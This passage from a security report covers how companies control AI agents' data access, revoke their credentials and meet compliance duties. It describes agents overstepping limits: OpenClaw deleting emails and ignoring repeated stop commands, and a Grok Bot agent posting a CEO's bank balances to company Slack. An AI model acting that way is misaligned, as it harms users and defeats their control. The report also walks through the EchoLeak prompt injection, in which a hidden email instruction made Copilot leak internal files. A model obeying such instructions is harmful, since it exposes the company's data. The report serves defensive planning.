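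A sales agent built on another company's platform may also ignore a label that has no encryption, unless its harness checks for labels. If the label encrypts the file and the company leaves the agent's account off the list of readers, the agent receives text it can't decrypt.

Permission to view but not copy is a weaker protection, because the program that displays the file has to enforce it. Even Microsoft's own Copilot in the Edge browser can use encrypted text from an open tab when the employee lacks the EXTRACT right, unless the company also uses DLP in Edge. For files that an agent must never repeat, denying its account any access is safer than letting it view them.

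### EchoLeak, an attack that researchers found first

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built a working demonstration of an attack on Copilot and reported it privately to Microsoft. An outsider could obtain internal data by sending an employee one email, without the employee clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the flaw from the researchers' account. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the outsider's email together with internal files. Hidden instructions in the email could then make Copilot write an answer that caused the employee's software to send details from those files to the attacker.

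The flaw put at risk the emails and files that Copilot could read for that employee. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. It fixed the problem on its servers in May, and Aim published the findings on June 11.

The demonstration got past all three of Microsoft's relevant defenses. A filter for hidden instructions did not flag the email, a filter for outside links missed the one in Copilot's answer, and a list of approved destinations included a Microsoft service that could relay the data. Copilot could not send email by itself, so withholding that ability from an agent is not enough if the software that displays its answers can contact the internet.

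No control at all separated strangers' text from the company's files. Reddy and Gujral recommend separating the two within the prompt. They add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options that keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations but make it somewhat less useful. The sales agent could not use such an option, because it has to handle strangers' messages.

A DLP rule might have limited the damage. If a rule had made Copilot skip a confidential file, no email could have made it reveal the contents. Microsoft introduced such rules in November 2024, two months before the demonstration, and extended them to labeled emails between June and September 2025, according to a Microsoft notice.

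Microsoft's repair blocked one attack, but researchers have since found another. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a team described an attack that made Copilot leak a password from a user's inbox. Newer models resist prompt injection better in tests, but a company still has to plan for a successful attack.

### A product fault in the label rule

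In Copilot's next failure, which involved no attacker, customers reported on January 21, 2026, that Copilot Chat was summarizing emails labeled confidential, although their companies had DLP rules against it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a February 3 notice in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by February 10.

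The exposure was probably small. In a statement carried by the radio station WFMD, Microsoft described the emails as ones the user had written, so Copilot was mostly showing people summaries of their own messages. But the rule had failed for at least 13 days before Microsoft's notice, in a folder that contains every message an employee has sent. The sent folder of the northern sales mailbox holds quotes to every customer in the region, so a similar fault in an agent that answers customers could put one customer's terms into a reply to another.

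Of the two controls, only the DLP rule could have protected sent mail and drafts, and it was broken. Whoever encrypts a message keeps all rights to it, including EXTRACT, so encryption does not stop Copilot from showing people text they encrypted themselves.

The rule was in the right place, since it was meant to act before Copilot read the message. Companies could not inspect Microsoft's code, but they could have tested the result. After the repair, the writer at Office 365 for IT Pros sent a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about the project. Copilot said it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. The article remarks that Sent Items seems an easy folder to include in such a test. A company could plant a similar message in every folder its agent can reach and repeat the question after each update.

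### The OpenClaw deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked the local agent OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction included "don't action until I tell you to" (from her posts, reproduced in Willison, 2026). The same approach had worked on a small test inbox.

Yue's real inbox was much larger and triggered compaction, in which a harness replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary to stay within the amount of text the model can process at once. Yue wrote that the agent lost her original instruction during compaction. It then began deleting emails.

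Screenshots show Yue asking at 6:00 p.m. what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but it kept issuing commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford as saying at a conference in Barcelona that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". That seems too strong, because the agent's notes in the screenshots describe clearing messages older than February 15 that were not on a list to keep. The notes also mention moving messages to the trash, and mail services usually let people recover those for some weeks.

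Yue called it a "rookie mistake", and no attacker was involved. OpenClaw was also at fault for ignoring her messages, but her setup allowed that behavior to do damage. The agent had permission to delete email, and only an instruction in the conversation restrained it. If the mail service had given it read-only access, she would only have missed out on a list of suggestions when the agent lost that instruction. The service could also have required her to approve each batch of deletions through a check outside the agent's control.

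The small test inbox was also inadequate because it tested whether the agent understood the instruction but could not trigger the fault that appeared only when there was too much mail.

### Private bank balances in a company Slack

Shane Mac, a software company's chief executive, set up several personal agents with Grok Bot, including one that acted as his finance chief and was supposed to send him a monthly report on his bank accounts. In October 2026, Mac wrote that it had posted his balances "into our company Slack. As me." The report also listed his spending, including septic drains for a home gym. When Mac complained, the bot accepted the blame and offered to delete the message, but his colleagues had already seen it. *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Mac's posts and his exchange with the bot.

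According to Heaton, Mac had told the agent to report only to him, in a group chat named "My Personal Exec Team". The agent instead chose a channel called "Exec-team" in his company's Slack. It could reach that channel because Mac had connected his work Slack to another of his agents, and all of them shared the same connections. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) adds that the agents shared one cloud computer.

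This was a mistake, partly Mac's and partly the product's. Mac had limited the agent to reading his accounts, and that limit worked, since the agent moved no money. But it did not control where the agent could write. Mac lacked the separation that a work profile provides on a phone. If the finance agent had had its own connections, with no access to Slack, it could not have sent the report to his colleagues by confusing two similar names.

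Heaton points out that the same mistake can also happen in reverse. If the northern manager connects a personal agent to both the sales mailbox and a family group chat, Harlow's contract could end up in the chat. Mac afterwards disconnected everything, including his calendars and payment services. A company can avoid the need for this by refusing to let one agent connect to both work and personal accounts, at least for the work accounts it administers.

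### Which data controls still work

Encryption protects data from a misdirected agent much as it does on a stolen phone, since neither can reveal a contract it cannot decrypt. The phone and laptop controls also remain useful for AI apps that employees run themselves. A work profile blocks a personal AI app from opening work files, a managed AI app can limit copying, and a DLP rule on a laptop can stop an upload to ChatGPT.

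Other controls have to move from the device to the mail or file service, because an agent in a data center never runs on the device. Instead of limiting copying, the organization decides whether to give the agent the text at all. A separate set of connections for each agent replaces the separation between work and personal apps. The service also has to limit what the agent can do to the mailbox, since an instruction to ask first can disappear from the conversation. It can also keep deleted messages for a fixed period, so that after a mistake like Yue's, the mail can be restored in an afternoon.

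A PIN and a block on pasting do nothing against an agent that receives text directly from the mail service. Searching outgoing mail for patterns is still worth keeping because it catches a card number that the agent copies exactly, but it can't be the main protection for information that an agent can rephrase.

Harlow's price is still hard to protect with all of these controls in place. The sales agent has to read the price to answer Harlow, so the company can't use encryption or a label to keep it from the agent. A token limited to the record of the customer who wrote, together with the limit on recipients, would keep the price from Harlow's competitors, but both limits depend on the customer record being correct. If someone has changed the address in that record, the agent will send Harlow's price to the wrong person even if every control works as designed.

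## Withdrawing access and securing the management system

When an employee loses a phone or leaves the company, an administrator has to cancel access that may be open in a dozen applications. This can take anywhere from seconds to hours to take effect. The delay matters more for an AI agent, which can make thousands of changes while its old credentials still work. An attacker who gains control of the system that withdraws access can also do great damage. In March 2026, attackers reportedly used device management software to wipe computers and phones at Stryker, a maker of medical equipment.

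### When an employee leaves

Suppose a salesperson resigns to join a competitor and still has a work phone and laptop. An administrator disables the salesperson's account in Entra, revokes the refresh tokens so that apps can't renew their access, and disables both devices in the company's directory. According to Microsoft, the salesperson then can't obtain new tokens for any application tied to Entra. Access tokens already issued normally keep working until they expire, by default after an hour.

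Many web applications issue their own session cookie after sign-in, and Entra can't cancel it. Entra can notify connected applications of the departure through an automatic update that typically runs every 20 to 40 minutes, and some applications then end the session. For the others, somebody has to remove the salesperson's account by hand.

The administrator also sends the phone a wipe command, which can reset a managed phone completely or erase only the company's data from the managed apps on a personal one. The phone has to be online to receive the command, so if a thief keeps it offline, only its encryption and PIN protect the customer lists stored on it.

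### How services learn that access has ended

An access token can keep working after an administrator disables the account because most services check the token without contacting Entra. The customer database relies on what is written in the token, so it can still accept one from an account that was disabled a minute ago. Microsoft tried shortening token lifetimes but found that this made applications less reliable without removing the risk.

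Continuous access evaluation addresses this by having Entra directly notify services such as Exchange, Microsoft's email service, when an administrator disables an account, resets its password or revokes its sessions. Exchange then rejects the account's next request, even if the token has not expired, and sends the app back to Entra for a new decision. Exchange can also report to Entra that a request came from an unexpected network address. Continuous access evaluation follows an OpenID Foundation standard for sharing security events between systems.

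Microsoft warns that an event may take up to 15 minutes to reach a service. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), from the security firm ERNW, reports shorter delays in most tests. SharePoint and Teams usually cut off access within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. The testers measured each case only three times, so the figures are rough.

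| What the salesperson still has | What ends it | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary access token | It expires | Up to 60 to 90 minutes |
| A token with continuous access evaluation | Entra notifies the service | Seconds to 5 minutes in most tests, up to 15 minutes according to Microsoft |
| A web application's own session | The application learns of the departure, or the session expires | 20 to 40 minutes between updates, if connected |
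| Files on the phone | The phone receives the wipe command | Until it next goes online |

Only 33 of the 740 Microsoft resources whose tokens the testers could inspect supported the faster method, and other vendors have no public way to add it to their own services. The app also has to request a token that supports it, so a thief with a stolen refresh token could request an ordinary access token instead, unless the company has tied the refresh token to a device. *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens CM0077* (2025), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, treats access tokens as impossible to revoke, which is still the safer assumption for most services.

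Tokens with continuous access evaluation can last up to 28 hours, because Microsoft relies on events to end them sooner. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that the longer lifetime is not necessarily an improvement. If nobody notices that a token was stolen, no event ends it, and the thief may be able to use it for more than a day. The ERNW testers found that requiring users to sign in again at a set interval brings the lifetime back to 60 to 90 minutes, whatever interval the company chooses.

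Removing the salesperson from a group is a poor substitute for revoking their sessions, because changes to groups and conditional access rules can take up to a day to reach services such as Exchange.

### What an agent can do in an hour

The number of changes someone can make with a token after the company decides to withdraw it is:

changes = rate of work × time until the token stops working

Suppose a person makes two changes a minute and an agent makes two a second. These rates are illustrative, not measurements.

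| Time until the token stops working | Person, 2 changes a minute | Agent, 2 changes a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2 | 120 |
| 5 minutes | 10 | 600 |
| 60 minutes | 120 | 7,200 |
| 24 hours | 2,880 | 172,800 |

An agent that waits for a model's answer before each change may work more slowly than this, but one that edits records with a script could work much faster. At the rates in the table, the company would have to cut the agent off within a minute to limit it to the 120 changes a person could make in an hour. Exchange often took longer than a minute to cut off access in the ERNW tests.

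The company can also limit how quickly an agent changes records. A sales agent that answers 200 emails a day rarely needs to change more than 60 customer records an hour. If the customer database enforces that limit, a 60-minute token allows 60 changes instead of 7,200.

The formula also leaves out the time before anyone notices. If the northern agent starts altering records at 2 a.m. and the sales team arrives at 8, the agent could make 43,200 changes in those six hours, renewing its tokens as usual. In that case, an earlier alarm would help more than faster revocation.

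### Stopping the agent and revoking its access

OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate operations. Stopping a task may leave another service with a valid token, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way.

Suppose a hostile email makes the northern agent change customers' delivery addresses. An administrator shuts down the agent's harness, which stops the agent. But the agent had already started a helper to update old orders, and the helper keeps running with its own token. Anyone who copied the agent's token or the helper's can also keep using it.

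If the administrator only disables the agent's identity, Entra stops issuing it new tokens, but the harness keeps using the tokens it already has. The database may also finish a bulk update it accepted earlier, and the mail server may send replies already in its queue.

The administrator therefore has to do both and then check the database and mail server for work that is still running. The stop control also has to work outside the agent's conversation, unlike the messages Summer Yue typed to OpenClaw.

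Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* describes how an administrator can disable one agent identity or a blueprint, such as the one that the five regional sales agents share. In a wider emergency, the company can use conditional access to block all agents, with separate rules for agent identities, agents' user accounts and employees who use agents. All of these controls stop Entra from issuing new tokens. A company should test the rules in report-only mode well before it needs them.

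Even the wider block can miss some agents. Older versions of Microsoft's tools gave agents ordinary program accounts, which a rule for agent identities does not cover. Some Microsoft products may also switch to such accounts when agent identities are unavailable, which would leave the agent with fewer controls than before.

Continuous access evaluation is more limited for software than for employees. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it covers only requests through Microsoft Graph, the interface that programs use to reach Microsoft 365 data. It supports service principals for a company's own applications, and the developer has to opt in. Microsoft gives these programs tokens that last 24 hours. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) reports that Microsoft published a post in August 2026 on instantly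 revoking service principals' tokens.

Microsoft's page on agent identities mentions that continuous access evaluation can prompt a new access decision, but the feature's list of supported accounts does not include agent identities. A company should disable a test agent and time how long its requests continue to work. If the customer database comes from another vendor, the agent's token for that database will probably keep working until the token expires, even after the agent is disabled.

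### Helpers, schedules and agents without an owner

To find all the activity that the northern agent started, the company needs a record of each helper the agent launched and each token it passed on. OpenAI recommends revoking the narrowest authority involved and confirming that delegated work has stopped. If only the order-updating helper went wrong, the company could disable that helper's access and let the agent keep answering customers. The helper needs its own credential for this, because revoking a shared one would also stop the agent.

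Schedules can restart an agent that someone has stopped. The company's server might launch the northern agent every morning at six, so an administrator who shuts it down at midnight stops it for only six hours. The agent may also have scheduled follow-up emails in a separate service. The agent's record should list every schedule that can start it and every service where it can schedule work.

When the northern region's manager leaves, disabling the manager's account prevents an agent with delegated access from renewing that access, but the sales agent keeps running under its own identity. The manager's personal Dot loses its connection to the mailbox, but any customer messages it has already copied elsewhere remain.

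A company that finds an agent without an owner may not know what depends on it. Disabling the agent's identity is safer than deleting it, because the company can reverse the change if, for example, the sales team complains that quotes have stopped. Disabling also keeps the agent's details available to anyone investigating it. If the agent only prepares quarterly reports, a few weeks may not be long enough for anyone to notice that it has stopped.

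On December 3, Microsoft announced a preview feature that stops important directory entries from being permanently deleted for seven days after someone first deletes them. A paid plan, also in preview, keeps daily backups for up to 30 days, compared with seven in the standard plan. A company should check whether these features cover its agent identities, and it should practice restoring one.

### The records needed to repair the damage

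OpenAI recommends adding the tool, the destination and any approvals to the log that links each action to its agent and task. It also distinguishes blocked attempts from completed changes. If the northern agent tried to alter 7,200 addresses and the database accepted 300, the company needs to help only the 300 customers whose addresses changed.

The company also needs the old values to restore those 300 addresses. A log entry that reads "record updated" shows which record to examine but not what it contained. The database could keep earlier versions, or the harness could save the old value before each change. Restoring the whole database from the previous night's backup would be quicker, but it would erase every correct change salespeople had made since.

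If the agent sent Harlow's price to a competitor, the log can at least show who received it and the exact text sent, so the company can tell Harlow what the agent revealed.

Entra records the creation of an agent identity as "add service principal", the same entry it uses for ordinary programs, so an investigator who searches action descriptions only for the word "agent" could miss the event. A separate field, agentType, distinguishes agents from other accounts.

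OpenAI suggests practicing the response before giving agents broad autonomy, with drills for a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data. It would let automated systems take only limited containment steps that the organization has approved in advance. For the sales agent, one such step could be pausing outgoing mail when the agent suddenly writes to 50 new addresses. The response plan should also specify who can restart the agent and what they must check first.

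### The CrowdStrike update

The software that protects a company's computers can also disable them all. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on customers' Windows computers. The software runs deep inside Windows, and the error crashed the computers. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. The failures disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks.

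CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that did not repair computers that had already crashed. On many of them, someone had to start recovery mode and delete the faulty file, which could also require a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. No attacker was involved. CrowdStrike had tested the update, but a flaw in its checking software caused it to miss the problem.

CrowdStrike had not released this type of update in stages. If it had sent the update to a small group of computers first, it could have seen them crash before the other machines received the file. It later adopted staged releases and gave customers more control over when they receive such updates.

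### The attack on Stryker

On March 11, 2026, a cyberattack disrupted Stryker's Microsoft systems worldwide. Krebs on Security (2026) cited an anonymous source who said the attackers appeared to have used Intune to send a remote wipe command to all connected devices. It also cited an Irish newspaper in which an unnamed employee said that personal phones with Microsoft Outlook had been wiped. Handala, a group linked to Iran, claimed responsibility.

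Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) confirm the attack and its effect on orders, manufacturing and shipping, but do not mention Intune or say how many devices were affected. A week after the attack, CISA (2026) urged US organizations to protect their device management systems, citing the Stryker case and the misuse of legitimate management software. The alert supports the anonymous source's account, though it does not describe the wipe.

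The number of devices erased is less certain. Handala, which had an obvious reason to exaggerate, claimed more than 200,000 systems. SlashID, a security vendor, cites public reporting in which a source put the total at nearly 80,000. Paganini (2026) reported tens of thousands in *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*.

Stryker initially reported finding no malware. By March 23, its investigators had identified a malicious file that ran commands and hid the attackers' activity but could not spread. If the attackers used Intune for the wipe, they did not need a file that could spread, because the management system could already reach every enrolled device.

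Shipping delays forced hospitals to reschedule some surgeries that required custom implants. MedTech Dive reported that Stryker did not restore its operations until the first week of April.

### Protecting a console for agents

A company that manages its agents from one console creates a similar risk. An attacker who controls the console could do harm without deleting anything, for example by changing the instructions of all five regional sales agents so that every quote asks customers to pay into a new bank account. The emails would come from the usual address, and the agents would be working as configured.

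Separating administrators' powers limits what an attacker can do with one stolen account. For device management, Health-ISAC's *Best Practices* recommends removing the bulk wipe permission from everyday administrator roles and letting each administrator wipe only an assigned group of devices. In the sales department, the northern team's administrator could edit the northern agent but not the shared blueprint. A different person would manage the accounts that have power over all five.

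Mass actions should also require a second administrator's approval. Intune can require this for wipes, deletions, scripts and changes to administrator roles, and Microsoft has extended it to compliance and configuration policies. The requirement has to cover every way of doing the same damage. In a Microsoft question session after the Stryker attack, a customer pointed out that it did not cover Autopilot reset, another command that can clear many computers at once. The customer also complained that Intune did not notify approvers of a pending wipe, and a Microsoft employee replied that the company was looking into it.

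Stopping an agent, however, should not require two people. If the northern agent is leaking prices at 2 a.m., the person on duty should be able to pause it, or all five agents if necessary, without waiting for anyone else. A false alarm would leave email unanswered for a few hours, and someone could reverse the pause in the morning. Deleting the agents, changing their instructions or widening their permissions can wait for a second administrator.

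The company should also introduce changes in stages. It could give new instructions to the northern agent first, check a day's replies, then extend them to the other regions. This trial would reveal an instruction that breaks every quote, but it could miss a fault that affects only the southern team's refund tool, so the company also needs a quick way to return each agent to its previous version.

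The central system may belong to a supplier. In October 2026, ConnectWise suspended its Cloud Backup service while a hacker was targeting Microsoft 365 users (Jones, *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users*, 2026). Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes the compromise to a state-backed group that used an AI agent system to speed up its work and abused application credentials in customers' Microsoft 365 systems. A company that depends on one supplier for both access and backups could lose its means of recovery in the same attack.

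Recovery plans therefore have to work without the console. The company should keep copies of the agents' approved instructions, tool settings and logs in a separate system that the console's administrators cannot erase. It also needs people who can do the work by hand, as Stryker's sales representatives did where manual ordering was possible. The company can test this by turning off the northern agent for a day and seeing whether the salespeople can keep up with the mailbox.

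## Compliance duties, costs and employee behavior

Device rules have cost some companies far more than the software that enforces them. Since late 2021, US regulators have fined financial firms more than $2 billion because employees discussed business on personal phones and the firms kept no copies. Employees have also sued their employers over phone bills and erased photos. Many of the same laws apply when a company uses an AI agent, and Europe has added new ones.

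### Fines for messages on personal phones

US securities law requires brokers and investment advisers to keep copies of their business messages, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can read during investigations. Brokers must keep messages for three years and advisers for five, according to *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*, a letter from the industry lobby group SIFMA, which wants three years for both. A firm's server can save copies of emails sent from work accounts, but the firm gets no copy when a banker sends a client a WhatsApp message from a personal phone.

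JPMorgan Chase was the first bank to pay a penalty, $200 million in December 2021. Total penalties had reached $2.01 billion by September 2022 (Fortune, 2022). The SEC later counted 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022 (*SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, republished by CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The law firm Troutman Pepper (2024) cites an SEC figure of more than 100 firms, which is higher than the number of actions probably because one action can name several firms. American Banker's *SEC's latest WhatsApp probe nets $393M from LPL, RayJay and more* gives a total above $3 billion, which seems to include fines from a second regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission.

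The SEC charged firms with failing to keep records and, in many cases, failing to supervise their staff. Finextra's *SEC penalises 26 more firms over WhatsApp communications* notes that supervisors and senior managers also used the unapproved channels.

The SEC's current leadership calls these cases a misallocation of resources and says the agency identified no direct investor harm in them. Harm is hard to find, though, when the messages weren't kept. In 2026 Commissioner Mark Uyeda said the SEC would no longer prioritize cases based only on firms' failure to keep messages (Compliance Week, 2026). But the SEC has declined to soften its earlier settlements (Holland & Knight, 2025), and firms still have to keep the messages. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, recently fined Ally Invest $850,000 over its records, according to Global Relay,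 which sells message-archiving software.

### Phone bills, erased photos and refusals to enroll

Customer service managers at the food company Schwan's Home Service used their own phones for work calls, and one of them, Colin Cochran, sued for reimbursement. In 2014 a California appeals court ruled that employers who require such calls must pay a reasonable percentage of the phone bill, according to Justia's *Cochran v. Schwan's Home Service*. Schwan's had argued that employees with unlimited plans paid nothing extra, and that Cochran's girlfriend paid his bill. The court found both points irrelevant, according to Mondaq's *Employees Entitled to Reimbursement of Reasonable Percentage of Cell Phone Bills*. The ruling reopened the question of a class action for 1,500 managers, and the California Supreme Court declined to review it (Kimberlin, 2014).

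The California law covers necessary work expenses in general. If the company expects the northern region's manager to answer customers with a Dot that the manager pays for, it would probably owe part of the subscription. The manager's claim would be weaker if the company already provided an agent that could do the job.

Saman Rajaee used his own iPhone for company email at Design Tech Homes, a Texas home builder. After he gave notice in 2013, the company's network administrator remotely reset the phone, erasing everything on it. Rajaee said he lost family photos and more than 600 business contacts. In 2014 a federal court rejected his claims under two federal laws. It found that the law on stored electronic communications did not cover files on his own phone. The computer fraud law required at least $5,000 in particular kinds of loss, such as the cost of investigating the damage, and Rajaee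 had not shown any. The court did not decide his claims under Texas law.

Design Tech Homes won that case, but many employees do not want employers to have that power over their phones. In a 2015 survey by the security company Bitglass, 57% of employees said they stayed out of their company's BYOD program to keep the IT department from seeing their personal data. So did 38% of IT staff, who presumably knew what the software could access. About two-thirds of respondents would have joined if the employer could protect its own data without being able to view, change or delete theirs. Bitglass had a commercial interest in this result because it sold an alternative to device management, but the result is consistent with the fears of the Michigan state employees described earlier.

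A company that asked to inspect the manager's Dot would probably meet the same objection. The Dot may be connected to a private mailbox as well as the sales mailbox, and its history could include a medical appointment next to Harlow's order.

### What happens after a written ban

These cases suggest that when a company bans something useful and offers no approved tool that works as well, employees may keep using it where the company can't see them. Chuvakin and Kaganovich write that dozens of security leaders have reacted to consumer agents by trying to block all agents, and that blocking earlier AI tools often increased unapproved use. They give no figures for that increase, and their employer, Google, sells AI tools that companies could approve instead.

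The banking cases only partly fit the pattern. Many of the fined firms had written rules against business messages on personal apps, and their employees sent them anyway. But the firms did provide email, though they often lacked an approved way to text clients who preferred texting. The SEC also fined only firms where it found missing messages, so a firm where a ban worked would not appear in the total.

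A better tool might not have been enough either. In 2024, Uyeda and fellow commissioner Hester Peirce dissented from one of the cases because firms did not seem to have "an achievable path to compliance" (quoted in Choe and Patrone, 2026, *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss*). Experts interviewed by Jarvis (2025) in *SEC Off-Channel Sweep Led To Recordkeeping Compliance* believe the fines led firms to work harder at keeping records, but their views don't show how many messages stayed hidden.

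Verizon found that most workplace AI users use personal accounts, but it did not separate employers that ban AI from those that have no policy, so the finding does not settle how well bans work. The evidence as a whole suggests that a written ban alone is weak and that a good approved tool removes one reason to break it.

A company can block employees' personal agents from its sales mailbox by refusing them access in its consent settings. Banks could not block bankers' private WhatsApp chats in this way because the chats never passed through the banks' systems. A salesperson could still paste customer emails into a private chatbot, but having to paste each one defeats much of the purpose of an agent.

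### Records for brokers, hospitals and auditors

If the sales agent worked for a brokerage, its emails to clients would be business messages that the firm had to keep for three years. FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* creates no new requirements for agents but reminds firms that the existing rules apply whatever technology they use. Compliance is fairly easy with the company's own agent, because it sends email through the company's mail server. A Dot that messaged clients from a manager's private account would recreate the WhatsApp problem, because the messages would be outside the company's systems.

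The duty to keep what the agent read is less clear. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that monitoring "may include" storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version was in use. According to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), this is much more specific than FINRA's advice the year before, but it is still advice. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* reports that FINRA also warns about agents that act without human approval, exceed their authority or are hard to audit. Saved prompts would help with auditing, since a saved reply shows what the agent told a client but not why.

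The US health privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals, insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them to record and examine activity in the systems that hold it, and to give each user a unique identifier. Letting an agent use a manager's login would defeat the purpose of both rules. HIPAA also requires these organizations to keep certain compliance documents for six years, and many apply the same period to access logs as a precaution.

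Companies listed on US stock exchanges must assess each year whether their internal controls keep their financial reports accurate. Auditors look for controls such as separation of duties, where, for example, the person who requests a refund can't also approve it. The southern team's AI sales agent has a tool for issuing refunds. If it can also approve them, the company has the same weakness as if one employee could do both.

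Having a second agent approve the refunds might not fix this. If both agents come from one blueprint, a single stolen key or hostile email could compromise both. The company would separate duties better if someone in finance approved the refunds, or if the accounting system paid only those that matched a recorded return.

### Employees' privacy in an agent's log

At his employer's request, Bogdan Bărbulescu, a sales engineer in Romania, set up a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers. In 2007 the employer recorded his messages for about a week, found private ones to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy. The courts had not properly considered whether the employer had warned him about the extent of the monitoring, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

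A full log of the northern agent's prompts could contain the same mixture. It would include customers' emails and whatever salespeople type to the agent, such as a request for help with a message about sick leave.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company needs a lawful reason to collect personal data. It may collect only what its purpose requires and keep the data only as long as necessary. An employee's consent is usually a poor legal basis, because people can't easily refuse their employer. In Germany, the works council, which represents employees, generally must agree before a company introduces technology that can monitor their behavior. The EU is considering amendments to the GDPR, but they were not yet law when White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* in summer 2026.

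These limits conflict with the security team's wish to keep everything. At 200 emails a day, the log would hold about 36,000 exchanges after six months, effectively duplicating much of the mailbox. Anyone who broke into the log could read Harlow's prices without access to the customer database.

As a reasonable compromise, the company could keep a short entry for each action (the time, the agent, the record opened and the recipient) for as long as the law requires, but delete the full prompts after perhaps 30 days and let only a few investigators read them before then. If someone discovers a leak three months later, the company would know that Harlow's price went to a competitor but might not know which text led the agent to send it. Storing a reference to the original email would help, as long as the mail server still has that email.

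### The EU AI Act's duties and dates

The EU AI Act covers the providers that develop AI systems and the organizations that use them, known as deployers. A deployer's heaviest duties apply to uses the law classes as high-risk. Answering requests for prices is probably not high-risk, but the sales agent could become high-risk if the company used it to manage its salespeople.

The European Commission's *Employment* page classes a law firm's AI system as high-risk if it assigns client work according to each lawyer's billing hours and speed in answering email. It does not class a courier company's system for detecting misrouted parcels as high-risk, because any monitoring of workers is incidental. By the same reasoning, the northern agent could probably pass a difficult inquiry to whichever salesperson is free without being high-risk, but it would probably be high-risk if it gave the best inquiries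 to the salespeople who replied fastest.

The law's exemption for minor tasks does not cover systems that profile people, according to a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). A manager who used the agent's security log to rank salespeople could therefore change the company's legal position without changing the agent.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor how the systems work, assign competent people to oversee them, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system. Deployers with reason to think a system presents a serious risk must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities.

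These duties were due to start in August 2026. A July amendment called the AI Omnibus postponed them, partly to give standards bodies time to finish the technical standards, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

| Duty | Starting date |
|---|---|
| Support employees' understanding of the AI they use | February 2, 2025, relaxed in July 2026 |
| Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious | August 2, 2026 |
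| Mark AI-generated content from systems that were on the market before August 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Oversight, logs and notice to workers for high-risk uses such as evaluating employees | December 2, 2027 |
| The same kinds of duty for high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

The second and third duties fall mainly on providers, but a company that builds its own sales agent may count as a provider. The agent's emails to European customers should therefore already identify the sender as an AI.

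Under the amended text published by the European Union, the postponement also means that a company that starts using a high-risk system before December 2027 generally falls under the new duties only if the system's design later changes significantly. Companies may find it hard to judge whether that has happened to an agent whose instructions change every few weeks. They also can't assume that no rules apply before December 2027, because the Act lets member states protect workers more strictly, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

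### NIST's planned overlays and other voluntary documents

NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalog of security controls for areas ranging from logins to backups. An overlay selects the controls that suit one kind of system and explains how to apply them. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents working together.

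Neither agent overlay was available when NIST last updated the project page on October 20, 2026. NIST had published a concept paper in August 2025 and, in January 2026, an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications. An agent overlay would let a company that already follows the catalog add agents to its existing audits instead of starting a separate program.

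US federal agencies must use the SP 800-53 catalog, but it is voluntary for private companies. NIST's zero trust architecture is also voluntary for them, and the practice guide from its agent identity project would be too. A customer can still make a voluntary document binding by writing it into a contract. For example, if Harlow were a defense supplier, it might require the company to follow certain NIST controls before sharing its order plans.

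### Licenses and staff time

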